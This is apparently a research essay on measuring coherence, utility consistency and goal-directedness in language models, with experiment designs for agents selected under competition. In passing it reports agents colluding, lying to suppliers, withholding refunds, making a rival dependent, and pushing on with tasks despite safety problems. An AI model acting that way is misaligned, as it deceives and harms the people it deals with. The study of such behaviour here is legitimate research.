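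The obvious way to test the effect of competition is to compare solo and Arena runs of the same model. Collusion can't be compared this way, because an agent without rivals has nobody to collude with. A model that colludes in the Arena has taken an opportunity, but competition may not have changed what it values. The same applies to a model that makes a rival dependent on its supplies, as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview did. Lies to suppliers and unpaid refunds are better measures because both can occur in either setting. Researchers would have to count lies per negotiation and unpaid refunds per complaint, because a model in the Arena may have fewer negotiations and complaints.

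Even then, an Arena run may differ from a solo run in several ways at once. Rivals take customers, send messages and set an example, and the prompt may threaten the less profitable agents with shutdown. Researchers could isolate the threat by running each model alone and among rivals, with and without the threat each time. Running a solo agent with fewer customers would show how much of the change comes from having less money. If dishonesty still rose among rivals, another run with rivals that never send messages would show whether competition itself or the other agents' messages caused the rise.

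## Direct measurements of coherence in language models

Andon Labs describes its vending-machine simulation as a test of long-term coherence, but a bank balance doesn't measure whether a model's choices fit one stable ranking. Other researchers have measured coherence more directly by fitting a ranking to thousands of a model's choices, separating its consistent errors from its scattered ones, or comparing what it achieves with what its abilities would allow. These studies compare models or tasks, but none varied how much competition a model had faced, so they can't show whether competition makes agents more coherent. Researchers could apply the same measures to agents produced by selection.

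### Fitting a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes, in both orders, and required the answer "A" or "B". Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as a random number with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

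Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

Suppose outcomes x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model chooses x over y and y over z 84% of the time each, and x over z 98% of the time. If the model still preferred x to y and y to z at those rates but chose z over x in most trials, no set of means could fit all three results, because x's mean would have to be both higher and lower than z's.

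The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models, and cycles were rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

One result points the other way. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or another sum later, and found that the choices of larger models increasingly fit a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum n months away has its value divided by 1 + kn. With k = 0.1, $1,800 in a year is worth $818, so the agent takes $1,000 now. If both payments are delayed by two more years, the $1,000 is worth $294 and the $1,800 is worth $391, so the agent prefers to wait for the $1,800. An agent like this will abandon its own plans,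 like the imagined soccer player with two discount factors. Mazeika and colleagues emphasize that hyperbolic discounting gives the distant future considerable weight. They did not test whether the models' preferences reverse in this way, since one payment was always immediate.

### Forced choices and framing

A model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to indicate indifference. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the study's main results did not replicate when a model could also choose indifference. In a separate survey experiment, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words often changed answers by more than the typical difference between countries. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered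 24 models the additional answers "equal preference" and "depends", which they chose for 48% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences.

This objection weakens claims about what models value more than it weakens the finding that cycles become rarer. The largest models would produce many cycles if they broke ties at random, and they produce few, so their forced answers must follow some order. But an answer of "depends" may indicate a preference gap, the kind at issue in the dispute over coherence theorems, and forcing a choice hides such gaps.

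The treatment of option order also matters, because averaging over both orders makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead counted cycles in the raw choices, where a habit of picking the first option could create them. Their 20 models also had to start work on whatever they chose. When the choice was between questions to answer, cycles were rarer in more capable models (r = −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that had a strong position bias). For a set of occupational tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

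Wang and colleagues argue that a position bias is also incoherent. The money-pump argument supports them, since a trader who chooses the order of the options can exploit the bias. The more capable models they tested also avoided tedious tasks more strongly, which would be surprising in an agent that cares only about its assignment. A model can become more consistent while keeping preferences unrelated to its task.

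### Testing whether a ranking extends to new cases

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting utilities to a fixed list is too easy a test. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A set about a medical treatment, for example, might run from slight relief to a complete cure. They compared all seven versions with the same unrelated statement. If a model prefers the treatment to the other statement, it should not switch when the treatment improves.

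Each model produced 3,000 curves of seven points, one for each pairing of the 100 sets with the 30 comparison statements. The table gives the share of curves that never fell as the versions improved.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest was less consistent than the middle one. The test is strict, because a curve fails if it has one small dip. It can also be too lenient, because a model that rejects the treatment no matter how good it is passes with a flat line. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that consistency simply grows with capability.

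### One noisy ranking or several

Utility fitting treats a model's inconsistencies as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. If noise were the only cause, a model that usually chose A over B and B over C would choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. In nearly all cases, the models violated this condition more than noise could explain. In one set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

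Several consistent rankings can produce such a cycle. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings at random for each question: A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five rankings, and these often predicted unseen comparisons better than a single ranking did. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices in the car dilemmas took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings, while Gemma 4 31B's took only one. But Gemma's choices of the funnier joke took 3.1, so a model with a single ranking in one domain may not have one in another.

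This resembles shard theory's picture of competing drives, but the rankings are not necessarily values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also had several rankings of American cities by population, which shows confusion about a fact. Two of them put Denver third and another put it 41st. The researchers have not yet checked whether the rankings correspond to anything inside the networks.

The mixture is also easier to exploit than the committee in Wentworth's example, which accepted a trade only if no member lost by it. A model that picks one ranking at random to decide each trade will accept each step of the cycle two thirds of the time and pay the fee whenever it does.

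### Consistent and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or differently on each attempt. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result lies from the correct one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. The measure of incoherence is the scattered share of the total:

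error-incoherence = variance / error

with both quantities added up over all tasks.

For coding tasks, the researchers recorded, as a list of ones and zeros, which of a project's automatic tests each attempt passed. Suppose a model always fails two tests out of ten. If it fails the same two every time, its error is 0.2, all of it bias, and its incoherence is 0. If it fails a different random pair each time, it passes every test 80% of the time. The error is still 0.2, but bias² is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 80%.

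The scattered share rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions in every model tested (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family). Models usually reason longer on hard questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared the shorter half of the attempts at each question with the longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were more scattered.

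Model size had a less uniform effect. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. As models grew, the share of error due to scatter fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less bias and less scatter, but bias shrank faster, so scatter made up more of the remaining error.

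Reasoning made choices more consistent in Ajayi and colleagues' test, but they turned reasoning on and off, whereas Hägele and colleagues mostly compared attempts that happened to be long or short. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the scattered share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more. Averaging four cuts the variance to a quarter, so a share of 80% would fall to 50%. An agent acting in the world usually can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

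### Whether scatter means the lack of a goal

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. The online essay *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that their definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. Under that definition, a model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, and one that almost never fails can be highly incoherent if its errors are scattered. In the discussion of the essay, the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

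A model's wrong answers in a science quiz do not reveal its goal, just as an archer's misses do not reveal what the archer is aiming for. Arrows that land all around the bullseye can come from an archer who has a goal but lacks skill, and arrows that always land to the left may come from a bent sight. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replies that the question is how a powerful model will still fail, and that an agent secretly pursuing another goal would show bias. The test would detect that bias only if it included situations in which the agent acts on that goal.

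*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result on reasoning length. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a longer argument can justify more. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the variance combines failures with different causes and remedies.

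### Achievement compared with ability

An agent may do badly because it can't do better or because it doesn't fully use its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the ratio

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result its abilities allow − random result)

where each result is an average over many attempts. A score of 1 means that the agent made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

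In one task, a model is asked to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it any number of times, with a random error each time. The researchers find the size of the model's errors in a separate task, where it only estimates a block's height. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose this simulated agent averages 16.6 cm, a random choice averages 15.0 cm, and the model averages 15.8 cm. The model gains 0.8 cm over a random choice and the simulated agent gains 1.6 cm, so the model's score is 0.8/1.6, or 0.5.

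The eight models in the study date from early 2025 or earlier. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks but did worse when it also had to work out the arrangement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property.

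The method assumes that a model tries its best on the small tasks. If it is careless there too, the researchers underestimate its ability and its score comes out too high. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may also reflect a competing goal, such as keeping answers short. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore adds a search inside the network for information about the goal. The agent in that study coped with changes to a task that didn't alter its difficulty, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behavior.

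A high score doesn't show that an agent is single-minded, because no rule conflicted with building the towers. *Just Do It!?* (2025) comes closer to testing this with agents that operate a computer. On average, they showed an intention to pursue the task despite problems of safety, feasibility or reliability in 80.8% of cases. Small models such as Qwen2.5-7B did so about as often as large ones but rarely finished, so counting only completed harmful tasks would have made them look more restrained than they were.

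### Measuring a population before and after selection

To use these measures on a bred population, researchers would test both the population and a neutral control at the start and after the last generation. Then

effect of selection = change with selection − change in the control

If cycles fall from 9% to 4% of triples with selection and from 9% to 7% without it, selection accounts for 3 percentage points of the fall.

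Every test that fits utilities should use the same outcomes. A good example to follow is *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which fits utilities to altered versions of a language model using 12,500 comparisons among 500 items. To see how much the results depend on the choice of items, it refits the utilities on 1,000 random samples of the items, using the same samples for every version. Researchers should report position bias separately, since selection might remove it without making preferences more consistent.

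The share of error that comes from variance can mislead when skill improves, because it can rise even as bias and variance both fall. Suppose bias² and variance both start at 0.10, so the share is 50%. If selection reduces bias² to 0.02 and variance to 0.06, the share rises to 75%. Researchers should therefore report bias and variance separately, on the same tasks each time.

Measuring goal-directedness after selection requires measuring the agents' ability again. If the towers in the earlier example grow from 15.8 to 16.2 cm, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.75 under the old estimate of ability. But if the agents have also become better at measuring, so that their abilities now allow 17.4 cm, the score is 1.2/2.4, which is still 0.5. In that case, selection has improved their skill without making them pursue the goal any harder.

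When agents inherit prompts, researchers also have to decide whether to measure the ability of the agent with its evolved prompt or that of the underlying language model. The silent calculators in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market got about 10% of problems right. That may be the best they can do with the evolved prompt in place, and if so, they score close to 1. The same language model got 94% right in the market that fined errors. Measured against that figure, the calculators score about 0.1, since random guesses are almost never correct. Reporting both scores would show how much of the shortfall comes from the inherited instructions.

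The testing would be feasible. With ten runs in each of two conditions, and one agent chosen at random from each run before and after, fitting utilities would take 40 sets of 12,500 comparisons, or 500,000 in all. Ajayi and colleagues' method takes about 420,000 comparisons for a single model.
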